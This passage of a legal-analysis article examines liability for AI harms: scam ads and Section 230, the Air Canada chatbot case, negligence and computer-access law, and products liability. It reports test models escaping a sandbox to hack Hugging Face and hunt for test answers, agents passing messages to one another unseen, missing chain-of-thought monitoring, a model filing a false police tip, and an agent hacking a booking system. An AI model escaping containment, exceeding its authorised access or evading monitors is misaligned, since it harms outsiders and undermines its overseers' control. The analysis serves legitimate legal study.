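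Some of the evidence that could answer that objection is gone. On August 10, 2026, Pitts found that Meta had failed to preserve data showing how its tools altered the advertisements, which he called gross negligence. Meta said it took two years to discover that it had the data, an explanation Pitts found "simply not credible", according to The Standard. Where delivery records are incomplete, the court will assume that Meta used every alteration its software created for an advertisement. Meta must also pay Forrest's legal fees and costs from the dispute over the missing data.

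A company with poor records is usually harder to sue. Pitts's order removes much of that advantage and may leave Meta worse off than if it had kept the data. But the order gives companies less reason to create records, because the duty to preserve data covers only what exists. The order doesn't decide whether Meta is liable. Pitts was expected to hear Meta's immunity argument by the end of 2026.

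Scammers impersonated Forrest, while the plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* lost money to a scam. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes how they clicked on advertisements for investment groups, one of which appeared to feature the television investor Kevin O'Leary. The groups persuaded them to buy a Chinese penny stock whose price the scammers were inflating. According to the complaint, the scammers used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates new text and images to promote an advertiser's message.

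In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect Meta because, on the alleged facts, Meta's AI had written some of the false statements, even though scammers had provided the inspiration. He also let the plaintiffs' claims for negligence and aiding fraud continue. Meta argued that software, not people, had reviewed the advertisements. Seeborg replied that using software was Meta's choice and that "even a cursory look" would have aroused suspicion.

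In June, less than three months after that ruling, Seeborg dismissed the case because a 1998 federal statute blocks certain state-law suits over false statements connected with buying securities. To get around Section 230, the plaintiffs had argued that Meta helped make the false statements, and that argument brought their case within the 1998 statute. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July. In *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Goldman (2026) notes that the plaintiffs could try a federal securities claim but expects it to be very hard to win against Meta. The 1998 statute would not block a suit by the mother who paid fake bail, since she bought no securities.

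Plaintiffs who don't allege that Meta's AI created anything have generally lost even sooner. On the day of his first *Bouck* ruling, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, brought by financial professionals whom scammers had impersonated in similar advertisements. They complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, but he considered those algorithms neutral. They tried again, but in August he called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*. In Maryland, the owners of a real estate company sued Meta over scammers who occupied houses they didn't own and advertised them on Facebook. A judge dismissed that case under Section 230 too, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*.

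These rulings give a platform a reason to check the advertisements that its own AI writes, but almost no reason to check the ones that scammers write themselves, even if it recommends both to the same people. Meta could respond by screening what Advantage+ Creative produces, or by offering advertisers less help. Offering less help would reduce Meta's liability but might not reduce fraud, because scammers can make their images with someone else's AI.

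Contract law may offer a way around Section 230. In *Calise v. Meta*, a federal appeals court held in 2024 that Section 230 barred the plaintiffs' tort claims over scam advertisements but not their claim that Meta had broken promises in its terms of service. The trial court let that claim go forward in September 2025, a decision that *Court Fetishizes Facebook’s TOS Statement That It Takes “Appropriate” Content Moderation Actions* (Goldman 2025) strongly criticizes. In January 2026, Meta received permission to ask for an early appeal. Seeborg read Meta's terms differently in *Bouck*, as rules for users and statements of Meta's aspirations. If the contract claim in *Calise* survives, Meta's cheapest response may be to rewrite its terms.

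### The maker of the cloning tool

The mother might also sue the company whose software cloned her daughter's voice, if she could find out which one it was. She probably has no recording of the call, and even a recording might not identify the software.

Section 230 would be less of an obstacle to a claim against the company than to one against a platform. The scammer wrote the words, but the company's system produced the sound that deceived the victim. Under the reasoning in *Bouck*, the company helped create the lie. The company would cite *Suddeth* and argue that its tool is neutral because it reads out whatever a customer types.

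To hold the company liable for aiding fraud, she would generally have to prove that it knew about the fraud and gave the scammer substantial assistance. The call would have been far less convincing without the clone, which helps her show assistance. Knowledge is much harder to prove, because a company with 50,000 customers may be sure that some of them are criminals without knowing anything about this scammer.

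*Bouck* helps her only a little. Seeborg would not let Meta plead ignorance after it had chosen to have software review its advertisements. Goldman complains that the judge never properly considered when a machine knows something, or whether relying on automated review amounts to deliberate ignorance. If a cloning company's software flags scripts that mention bail and secrecy, and the company ignores the flags, a victim can argue that the company knew. A company that doesn't scan scripts avoids creating this evidence, so aiding liability could discourage screening unless courts also hold companies responsible for failing to screen.

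Negligence doesn't require knowledge of the particular fraud, but people usually have no duty to control what strangers do. Seeborg and Pitts both let negligence claims continue because Meta had allegedly taken an active part in making the advertisements, and the mother could make the same argument about a company that generates speech. The company would reply that the scammer's crime caused her loss. That defense is weaker when the crime was foreseeable, and companies selling voice clones today can foresee that criminals will use them. She would still need to show that a precaution such as a consent check would have stopped this scammer, who might have used another tool. Some courts may also hesitate to allow the claim because her loss is purely financial.

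Even if the daughter had a publicity claim over the same clone, it would not return her mother's money.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company whose own chatbot misleads a customer is much easier to sue, because the customer knows who the company is, the conversation is in writing, and the company usually has money.

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The words "bereavement fares" linked to a page that said passengers could not apply after traveling. Moffatt booked a flight, applied within a week, and exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words,"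 but the airline still did not pay the refund.

Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. To win a claim for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Unlike fraud, negligent misrepresentation doesn't require anyone to have known that the statement was false, so the tribunal didn't have to determine what the chatbot or its programmers knew.

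Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this implied the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", so the famous phrase is his rather than the airline's. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another, much as the Munich court later reasoned about Google's AI Overviews.

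In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the discounted tickets would have cost.

The decision settled the parties' obligations and makes the airline's argument look unattractive to other defendants, but it settles little else. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions. Air Canada did not supply the contract terms it relied on. It also did not say what kind of chatbot it used, so the case may not have involved generative AI.

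Most importantly for deterrence, Rivers did not have to decide how much testing a careful company should do. Air Canada offered no evidence of its precautions, and he found it careless mainly because two parts of its website gave conflicting information. A company that had tested its chatbot on thousands of questions about fares, or displayed a prominent warning, could have a much stronger defense. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) sensibly describes the ruling as an incremental development of older law on automated tools.

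The award is also too small to deter an airline. When a passenger like Moffatt pays full price and never claims, the airline keeps about $651 that it would otherwise have refunded. When a passenger claims and wins, the airline pays about $812. On those numbers alone, bad advice costs the airline money only if more than 80% of misled passengers pursue claims, and few people will do the work for $651. Embarrassment and the cost of handling complaints probably matter more. A year before the tribunal ruled, Air Canada told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

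### What public agencies can do instead

Government agencies can bring cases that individual victims have too little at stake to fund. James is also suing the company that operates Zelle, a payment network that lets people send money from their bank accounts, for enabling more than $1 billion in scams. *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit* (Pape, 2026) reports that a New York judge refused to dismiss the suit in July 2026. The allegations remain unproven, and an agency can pursue only a few companies at a time.

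The Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule, in effect since April 2024, prohibits falsely posing as a government agency or a business, including a business's officers. It lets the Commission seek civil penalties and refunds for consumers in federal court. The call from the fake chief executive would violate the rule, but the call from the fake daughter would not, because the rule does not cover the impersonation of private individuals.

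Like a fraud suit, the rule is weak against an impostor who is abroad or has no money. In February 2024 the Commission proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals, and to companies that supply goods or services they know, or have reason to know, customers will use for impersonation. "Reason to know" is easier to prove than the knowledge required for aiding fraud, so it would be risky for a cloning company to ignore obvious signs of fraud. But only the Commission could enforce such a rule, so its effect would depend on how often the Commission investigated toolmakers.

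## Negligence and the record of AI agents harming outsiders

Unlike an impersonation scam, harm that an AI agent causes to strangers can be unintended, and courts usually deal with unintended harm through negligence. No court appears to have decided a negligence claim over an AI agent that broke into an outsider's systems. Most of what the public knows about such injuries comes from AI companies' 2026 disclosures.

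### The incidents and the lawsuits

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had turned off some of their safeguards and put them in a sandbox, an isolated environment without general internet access. The models got out and guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the test answers. From July 11, they broke into its servers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of those servers, obtained some private data, and copied private test data into a public dataset. In an update on July 28, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had used four accounts on four other online services.

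Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

That announcement led Anthropic to review its own tests, and it found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) notes that two of the three had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts the later total at four incidents, all in tests that the same partner had built. Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Independent Tribune's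 *When AI goes rogue* reports that Meta blamed a configuration mistake by Irregular, an outside firm that runs security tests for it.

On October 9, Anthropic published a report on other unintended actions that its models had taken on real websites. In one case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to recall someone "matching the description", though the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the report as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News'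 *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, and the police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

An ordinary user's agent can also harm a stranger. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a man in Australia who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and took another person's place.

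None of the direct victims appears to have sued. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he had no plans to, though he worries about agents whose makers are not accountable for them. Hugging Face has worked closely with OpenAI since the break-in, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models for cyber defense. Companies in the same industry often have reasons like these not to sue each other. The person who lost a place in the fitness class had almost nothing to gain from a lawsuit.

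Parties other than Hugging Face filed the two reported suits over the break-in at the company. Lotz reports that the nonprofit that sued in September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), says it was injured by having to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. California's highest court accepted a similar theory of injury from a doctors' association in 2023. But LASST is seeking only a court order because it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which does not give private plaintiffs damages.

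California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He calls the company's conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. He wants the court to change OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He also wants civil penalties. A group of 15 states has demanded more information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

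According to reports, neither suit relies on negligence. The break-in is still the best available case for working out how a negligence claim would go, because OpenAI has published so much about what happened.

### Duty and breach

If Hugging Face changed its mind and sued OpenAI for negligence in California, it would first have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, even though the two companies had no contract covering the test. People generally owe strangers reasonable care when their own activities create a risk of injury, as drivers do to pedestrians.

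Hugging Face could more easily show that it was owed a duty than the mother who lost $9,000 to a cloned voice. The maker of the cloning tool can argue that it had no duty to control a criminal who used its product. No outside criminal was involved in Hugging Face's case. OpenAI chose the models, the test and the safeguards, and ran everything on its own computers. Its best argument against a duty concerns the kind of loss Hugging Face suffered.

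Hugging Face would next have to identify something that a reasonably careful company would have done differently. HSF Kramer, a law firm, expects disputes of this kind to turn on the record of which safeguards were in place and why. OpenAI has already published much of that record, which suggests several possible failures:

- OpenAI did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on the test. These monitors read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct. OpenAI was already using them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents.
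- It resumed testing in July, within days of a security incident that its agents had caused, without understanding how they had been communicating and reaching the internet.
- It gave the agents tasks that they may have had no legitimate way to finish. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198.

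OpenAI has a reasonable explanation for turning off some safeguards. It wanted to find the limits of what its models could do, and testers learn little about the abilities of a model that refuses to attack anything. Developers need this information to decide how to protect a model before releasing it, so a court should not treat every dangerous test as careless. OpenAI had also tested the sandbox, and the models got out through previously unknown flaws.

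That explanation does not account for the missing monitors. A monitor can alert staff when a model attacks an outside company without changing the model's abilities, so it need not distort the measurement. Under the Hand formula, the burden of extending an existing monitor to another test was probably small compared with the risk of letting skilled hacking agents run unwatched. A jury could accept OpenAI's reasons for reducing the safeguards and still find it careless for not monitoring the agents.

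OpenAI's use of impossible tasks is a weaker ground for a negligence claim. OpenAI could have removed the tasks or rewarded agents for stopping, and it now says it is training models to stop safely. But researchers often keep unsolved tasks in a test to see whether a new model can solve them, and jurors would have little to compare OpenAI's decision to keep them with.

Since the incident, OpenAI has required monitoring whenever its more capable models are trained or tested with tools. Hugging Face probably couldn't use this change to prove to a jury that OpenAI was careless, because American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a company's later safety improvements for that purpose. The rule exists so that companies don't put off repairs for fear of helping someone sue them.

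### Factual cause and foreseeability

Hugging Face would also have to show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the break-in.

OpenAI has come close to conceding this. It says that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That statement is unusually helpful to a plaintiff, but by August OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' ability to catch this kind of behavior. Hugging Face would have to show that the monitors OpenAI had in early July would also have alerted the security team, and that someone would have stopped the test in time.

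The second point is not obvious, because staff had seen warning signs before and had not permanently stopped the agents. But an automatic alert about an attack in progress is harder to ignore than an odd message between agents.

OpenAI also found that using the instructions and controls from its public ChatGPT product could reduce a model's tendency to compromise computer systems by a factor of more than 100. This supports Hugging Face's case on causation, though OpenAI measured the reduction with an evaluation it built after the incident. A jury would also have to decide whether OpenAI could have used those controls and still learned what it wanted to know.

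The harm must also have been foreseeable. In July, HSF Kramer wrote, based on the first disclosures, that OpenAI had not foreseen what its agents would do. OpenAI's August account makes that harder to argue. By late May, an internal team had seen an agent leaving messages for other agents and had seen agents accessing the internet when they should not have. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders who handled it did not know how significant the earlier observations were.

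Their ignorance would be a poor defense, because courts in negligence cases generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. Otherwise, a company could protect itself by keeping warnings from anyone senior. Actual malice in a defamation case, by contrast, depends on what particular people knew or recklessly disregarded.

Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. An unauthorized attack is the obvious danger when a company gives hacking exercises to agents that have already got around its limits. OpenAI could reply that seeing an agent reach the internet is very different from expecting it to break into another company, but that argument is weaker because OpenAI was testing the agents on hacking.

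### Why each disclosure makes the next incident more foreseeable

A court judges a company by what it knew or should have known when it acted. A developer running a similar test in 2027 could no longer say, as it could have in 2024, that no agent had ever escaped and attacked a stranger. A reasonable company would now estimate a higher P, the probability of harm in the Hand formula, so precautions that once seemed excessive may count as ordinary care.

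Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) makes this point about the next organization whose agents do something similar. OpenAI also helped remove the defense for everyone, including itself, when it wrote in July that it expected such incidents to become "more commonplace" and in August called this one a "warning shot".

In claims over the other incidents, Anthropic could say that it had less warning than a company would have today. Its intrusions took place before it had read OpenAI's announcement, and its model sent the false police tip three days before that announcement. Anthropic could not say the same about a new intrusion in December.

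Farrell (2026) reports in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* that an OpenAI spokesperson complained, in response to California's suit, that the state was singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. In a negligence case, that statement would support the plaintiff's argument that companies knew about the danger, although it might also help OpenAI show that its precautions were no worse than its rivals'. It may still be a fair objection to the prosecutor's choice of target.

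A company that publishes an account of its mistake puts its competitors on notice, so they face more liability if they ignore it, even if nobody sues the first company. But publishing gives potential plaintiffs evidence against the first company, which gets little of the benefit when its rivals become more careful. A company worried only about liability would therefore prefer to read other companies' reports and publish none of its own.

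### Whether Hugging Face lost anything that negligence law covers

Loss may be the hardest part of the claim to establish. Hugging Face bore the costs of investigating the break-in, replacing credentials and securing its servers, but nobody was hurt and no equipment is known to have been destroyed. Courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to the plaintiff's body or property.

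The rule exists because financial harm can spread almost without limit. A leak that began at a natural gas well near Los Angeles in 2015 lasted months and drove thousands of residents from their homes. Nearby businesses lost their customers and sued the gas company. In 2019, the California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover these losses in negligence, even though the losses were foreseeable. The judges saw no sensible way to decide which of the many affected businesses should be paid.

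That worry hardly applies to Hugging Face, which was the direct victim of the intrusion, unlike a shop that lost trade because people had left the area. Hugging Face could also argue that its loss was not purely economic, because the models had taken control of servers it used to run its business. But courts disagree about whether interfering with data or software counts as damage to property, and Hugging Face may have rented the servers from a cloud provider.

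California also makes an exception when the parties have a special relationship. In 1979, its highest court let a restaurant sue a contractor that had taken too long to renovate the building, even though the restaurant's contract was with the landlord. The work was meant to benefit the restaurant, and the contractor knew the restaurant would lose business if the work was late. OpenAI's test was not meant to affect Hugging Face, so this exception fits badly.

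Suppose the response cost Hugging Face $2 million. If a court treats that as damage from interference with property, OpenAI could owe the full amount, less any share blamed on Hugging Face's own security. If the court treats it as purely economic loss, OpenAI could owe nothing, however careless it was. This classification could affect a developer's decisions more than a jury's view of its monitoring.

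The rule is even harsher on victims of small incidents. The Philadelphia police lost perhaps a few minutes of staff time. If officers had questioned an innocent person because of the tip, that person might have had a claim, though claims for distress or harm to reputation raise other difficulties. A spam filter prevented that harm, and negligence law does not impose liability unless harm occurs. Anthropic had good reasons to fix its instructions, but it had no need to fear damages over this tip.

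### Inferring carelessness from the event

Most victims will know much less about what went wrong than Hugging Face does. They may be able to rely on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a court infer carelessness from the accident.

In the classic case, *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window in Liverpool onto a man in the street. He could not say who had dropped it or how. An English court held that he did not need to, because barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless, and the warehouse owner controlled the barrel. American courts adopted the rule and usually ask whether this sort of accident normally happens only when someone is careless and whether the defendant controlled what caused it.

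Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks courts could treat AI in the same way. She told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone, without "granular access to the underlying data". The victim would not have to explain why the model did what it did, which is hard to do because AI systems are opaque.

Negligence is easier to infer from some incidents than from others. The tests that Anthropic and Meta described resemble the barrel case, because someone left a hacking exercise connected to the real internet, which is hard to do without carelessness. But an outside testing firm was involved in each test, so the AI company and the testing firm could each argue that the other controlled the connection.

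OpenAI clearly had control, but it is not clear that it was careless. Very few agents have escaped from a sandbox, so courts have no experience of what usually causes an escape. OpenAI would say that even careful companies can't guard against flaws nobody has discovered. Judges faced a similar problem with early aircraft. They often refused to infer carelessness from a crash, because planes crashed so often for reasons nobody understood, but they became more willing to infer it as flying got safer. If developers learn to build reliable sandboxes, an escape will become much better evidence of carelessness.

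If a man asks an agent for a place in a fitness class and the agent hacks the booking system, a jury might infer that something was wrong with the agent. It would be harder to infer that the man had been careless, unless he knew that the agent behaved like this.

Despite an inference, the developer can still win the case by presenting evidence that it took reasonable care. This gives it a reason to keep good records, which partly offsets the incentive to keep poor ones.

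Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects plaintiffs to need help of this kind. He thinks American courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Plaintiffs would then have to show that a company was negligent in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system, while the industry is still working out what reasonable practice is. Calo still thinks negligence law can push companies toward better testing and controls, as he says it has in computer security.

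Calo's and Lior's views are compatible, because a court can require carelessness, as Calo expects, and still let a jury infer it, as Lior suggests. This approach would work best against mistakes that are obvious after the fact, such as leaving a test connected to the internet. It would work less well against a subtle flaw in training, because a defense expert could plausibly say that a careful developer would have missed it too.

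### Computer-access law and intent

Breaking into computers is also illegal under statutes aimed at hackers. The main federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which is primarily a criminal law but also lets victims sue. California has its own version, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act.

These computer-access statutes cover the kind of loss that Hugging Face suffered. The federal act counts the cost of responding to an intrusion, and California's lets victims recover the cost of checking whether someone altered their systems. But the federal act requires the defendant to have accessed the computer intentionally, and California's requires it to have acted knowingly. A victim of a runaway agent may therefore have no claim under these statutes if the defendant was only careless, and negligence law, which covers careless conduct, may not cover the loss.

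Cohen and colleagues see a way around the intent requirement. One part of the federal act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that turning off a capable model's safeguards and leaving it some connection to outside networks could be reckless. But recklessness is enough only for the damage; the access must still be intentional, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the models to enter Hugging Face.

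Their precedents have the same weakness, because both defendants meant to access the computers at issue, while OpenAI meant its models to attack only the targets in the test. In 1991, a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student who wrote a self-copying program to enter other people's computers. It spread across university and military computers and did far more damage than he expected. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a judge allowed a claim that a faulty remote update, which Porsche sent deliberately, had harmed cars' electronics.

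LASST faces this problem too. It alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness means believing something is very likely true and deliberately avoiding confirming it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control. The warnings in May and July partly support this allegation, but a company that misunderstands a warning is careless, not willfully blind. California's new law against blaming an AI system's autonomy, which LASST also cites, does not solve this problem, because the plaintiff must still prove what the people at OpenAI knew.

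### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading decision on AI agents and computer access involves Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, which has an optional agent that can find and buy things for the user. Amazon told Perplexity that its agents were not allowed to use the Amazon store, but Perplexity released Comet anyway. Amazon could have blocked the agent if it had identified itself, but Perplexity did not have it do so.

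Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal and California computer-access statutes. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's agent from customers' password-protected Amazon accounts while the case was under way. She found that customers could let the agent use their accounts but could not give permission on Amazon's behalf. An appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

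On August 4, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026). Judge Milan Smith focused on who had accessed Amazon's computers. The statute punishes "whoever" does so, which means a person or a company, and he considered the agent a tool. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's machine. The agent sends pictures of the screen to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Smith concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the agent's help, and that Perplexity had not.

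He also worried that if Perplexity were breaking a criminal law, ordinary customers might be guilty of helping it just by asking an agent to buy something. Courts resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, and they apply the same reading in civil suits under that statute.

The court ruled at an early stage, so it decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the existing evidence. Smith wrote that the court was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents or deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability in tort. He also left open whether a company with more control over its agent might itself be the one gaining access. The law firm Cooley reads this as a warning to companies whose agents are more autonomous or communicate directly with a website's servers.

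OpenAI's agents did both. They had no customer, and they reached Hugging Face from OpenAI's own systems rather than a customer's browser. If an agent is a tool and the person using it is the one who gains access, then OpenAI accessed Hugging Face in July, but that doesn't settle whether it did so intentionally or knowingly. A Comet user who asks for shoes from Amazon, by contrast, at least means to visit Amazon. A California court hearing LASST's case also doesn't have to follow a federal court's reading of the California statute.

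The fitness class incident falls between the two cases. The man meant his agent to use the booking system, so he probably accessed it in Smith's sense. But he presumably did not ask the agent to break in, and a court would have to decide whether permission to book a class ended when the agent began hacking.

The ruling creates a problem for deterrence because a developer can reduce its legal risk by changing how messages travel, even if the agent behaves exactly as before. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, advises developers that keeping the user's device as the point of contact is less likely to raise problems under the federal act. Goldman, in comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), expects courts to look more closely at what software providers do for their users, and to reach inconsistent results at high cost to defendants. He also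 notes that after the ruling, Amazon might sue users instead.

Websites can also enforce their terms of service, and Ropes & Gray mentions trespass to chattels, an old tort that covers intentional interference with someone's belongings. In California, that tort requires actual harm to the computer or the way it works. For that reason, the state's highest court in 2003 rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had sent critical emails to thousands of its workers. An agent that takes over servers might cause such harm, but one that quietly buys shoes does not.

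### Mobley v. Workday

Smith treated an AI agent as the user's tool. In a 2024 discrimination case, another federal court in California held that the software's supplier could be responsible for what the software did.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants. All of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday replied that it was only a software vendor and had made no hiring decisions.

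Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case. Federal discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents as well as the employer, and Mobley alleged that employers had given Workday the job of deciding which applicants to reject, which their own staff traditionally did. Lin distinguished this from a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by rules the employer typed in. She also saw no reason to treat decisions by software differently from decisions by people, because employers could then escape the law by automating their hiring. In 2025 she let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 that they could join his age-discrimination claim.

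The "agent" in this ruling is Workday, a company that can be sued and pay damages. Lin did not hold that software can be a legal agent, so the ruling does not settle whether a developer is vicariously liable when its AI system misbehaves. HSF Kramer describes that question as untested. Lin was also interpreting discrimination statutes, which define employers to include their agents, while negligence law has no such definition.

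Her reasoning would still help someone injured by an AI agent. The more a customer hands over to a vendor's system, the harder it is for the vendor to claim that it only made a tool. Her reasoning also favors placing liability on the party best able to prevent the harm. Thousands of employers may use the same screening software without being able to inspect it, while Workday can test it once for all of them. The two decisions are compatible because the user in *Amazon* chose the website and the task. They would conflict if an agent given only a vague instruction chose its own target.

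### What incident reports can prove

A company's incident report can be strong evidence in court. A defendant's statements are generally admissible against it, so a plaintiff could use OpenAI's account of the warnings in May without first finding the employees who saw them. A plaintiff can also use a detailed report to identify which records to request in discovery.

But a company chooses what to include in its report, and nobody has cross-examined the people who wrote it. OpenAI let two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behavior and publish their findings separately. Their work makes the account of the models more trustworthy, but it is less useful for judging whether managers acted reasonably, which a jury would have to decide.

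The reports are also a poor guide to how often agents harm outsiders. Anthropic found its incidents by searching hundreds of millions of transcripts, so a company that has reported nothing may have safer agents or may not have looked. Reports from victims can't make up for this, since two of the three organizations in Anthropic's first disclosure didn't know anything had happened. Bonta describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents involving "loss of control", but Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) notes that the press coverage does not explain what the 80 are.

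A report also cannot show why a company changed its behavior. OpenAI had already paused some training and expanded its monitoring by August 26, more than a month before LASST sued. Anthropic cut off internet access for its tests, although nobody appears to have sued it over them. Liability is supposed to produce precautions like these, and the companies' lawyers may well have had lawsuits in mind. But pressure from regulators and alarm at what the models had done, among other things, could also have prompted the changes, so the timing alone cannot show how much tort law contributed.

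## Products liability for chatbots and image generators

Products liability lets a plaintiff focus on what a company sold, whereas a negligence plaintiff has to find out what people at the company did wrong. This helps someone who saw what an AI system did but can't learn how its developer built it. But courts developed products liability for things like cars and water heaters, so someone harmed by a chatbot or an image generator first has to persuade a judge that software is a product.

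### Whether software is a product

Courts have had a good reason to hesitate before treating words or pictures as products. If a book's contents counted as a product, the publisher could owe damages whenever a reader acted on a dangerous idea in it, no matter how careful the publisher had been. The leading American ruling on chatbots, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), cites the earlier cases. One federal court refused to apply strict liability to the words and pictures in Dungeons & Dragons literature. Another rejected a mother's claim that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son.

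A person hit by a Lyft driver sued Lyft, claiming that its app had distracted the driver. In 2022, a Florida trial judge held that the app was a product for that claim because the alleged defect was in how the app worked, not in any idea it expressed. Judges disagree about whether social media apps are products. In 2023, one California judge thought Facebook was more like a service, while another held that defects in the functions of several social media apps could support a products liability claim.

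The pictures an image generator produces are expression, but its ability to digitally undress a stranger in a photo is a function that the developer chose to offer or failed to block.

### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test works best for accidents that people can judge from everyday experience, such as a soda bottle that explodes on a shelf.

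The risk-utility test compares a design's dangers with its benefits. Plaintiffs usually have to propose a safer alternative design that the company could reasonably have used. The test is close to the Hand formula, where the burden is the cost of the alternative design plus any usefulness the product would lose.

New York uses the risk-utility test. Florida's highest court chose the consumer expectations test in 2015 and doesn't require plaintiffs to show an alternative design. California lets plaintiffs use either test, and once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Putting that burden on the company greatly helps a plaintiff who can't inspect an AI model.

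The consumer-expectations test suits misbehaving agents better than deepfakes. A man who asks an agent to book a fitness class doesn't expect it to hack the booking system, but someone who asks an image generator to make a nude image of a coworker gets what they expected. The injured coworker isn't the consumer. Courts let bystanders sue over defective products, but she would probably have a better case under the risk-utility test, since a jury could weigh the harm to her against any value the feature has.

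### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google. Sewell used the app, but the ruling in her case also matters to people who don't, because it addresses whether a chatbot is a product.

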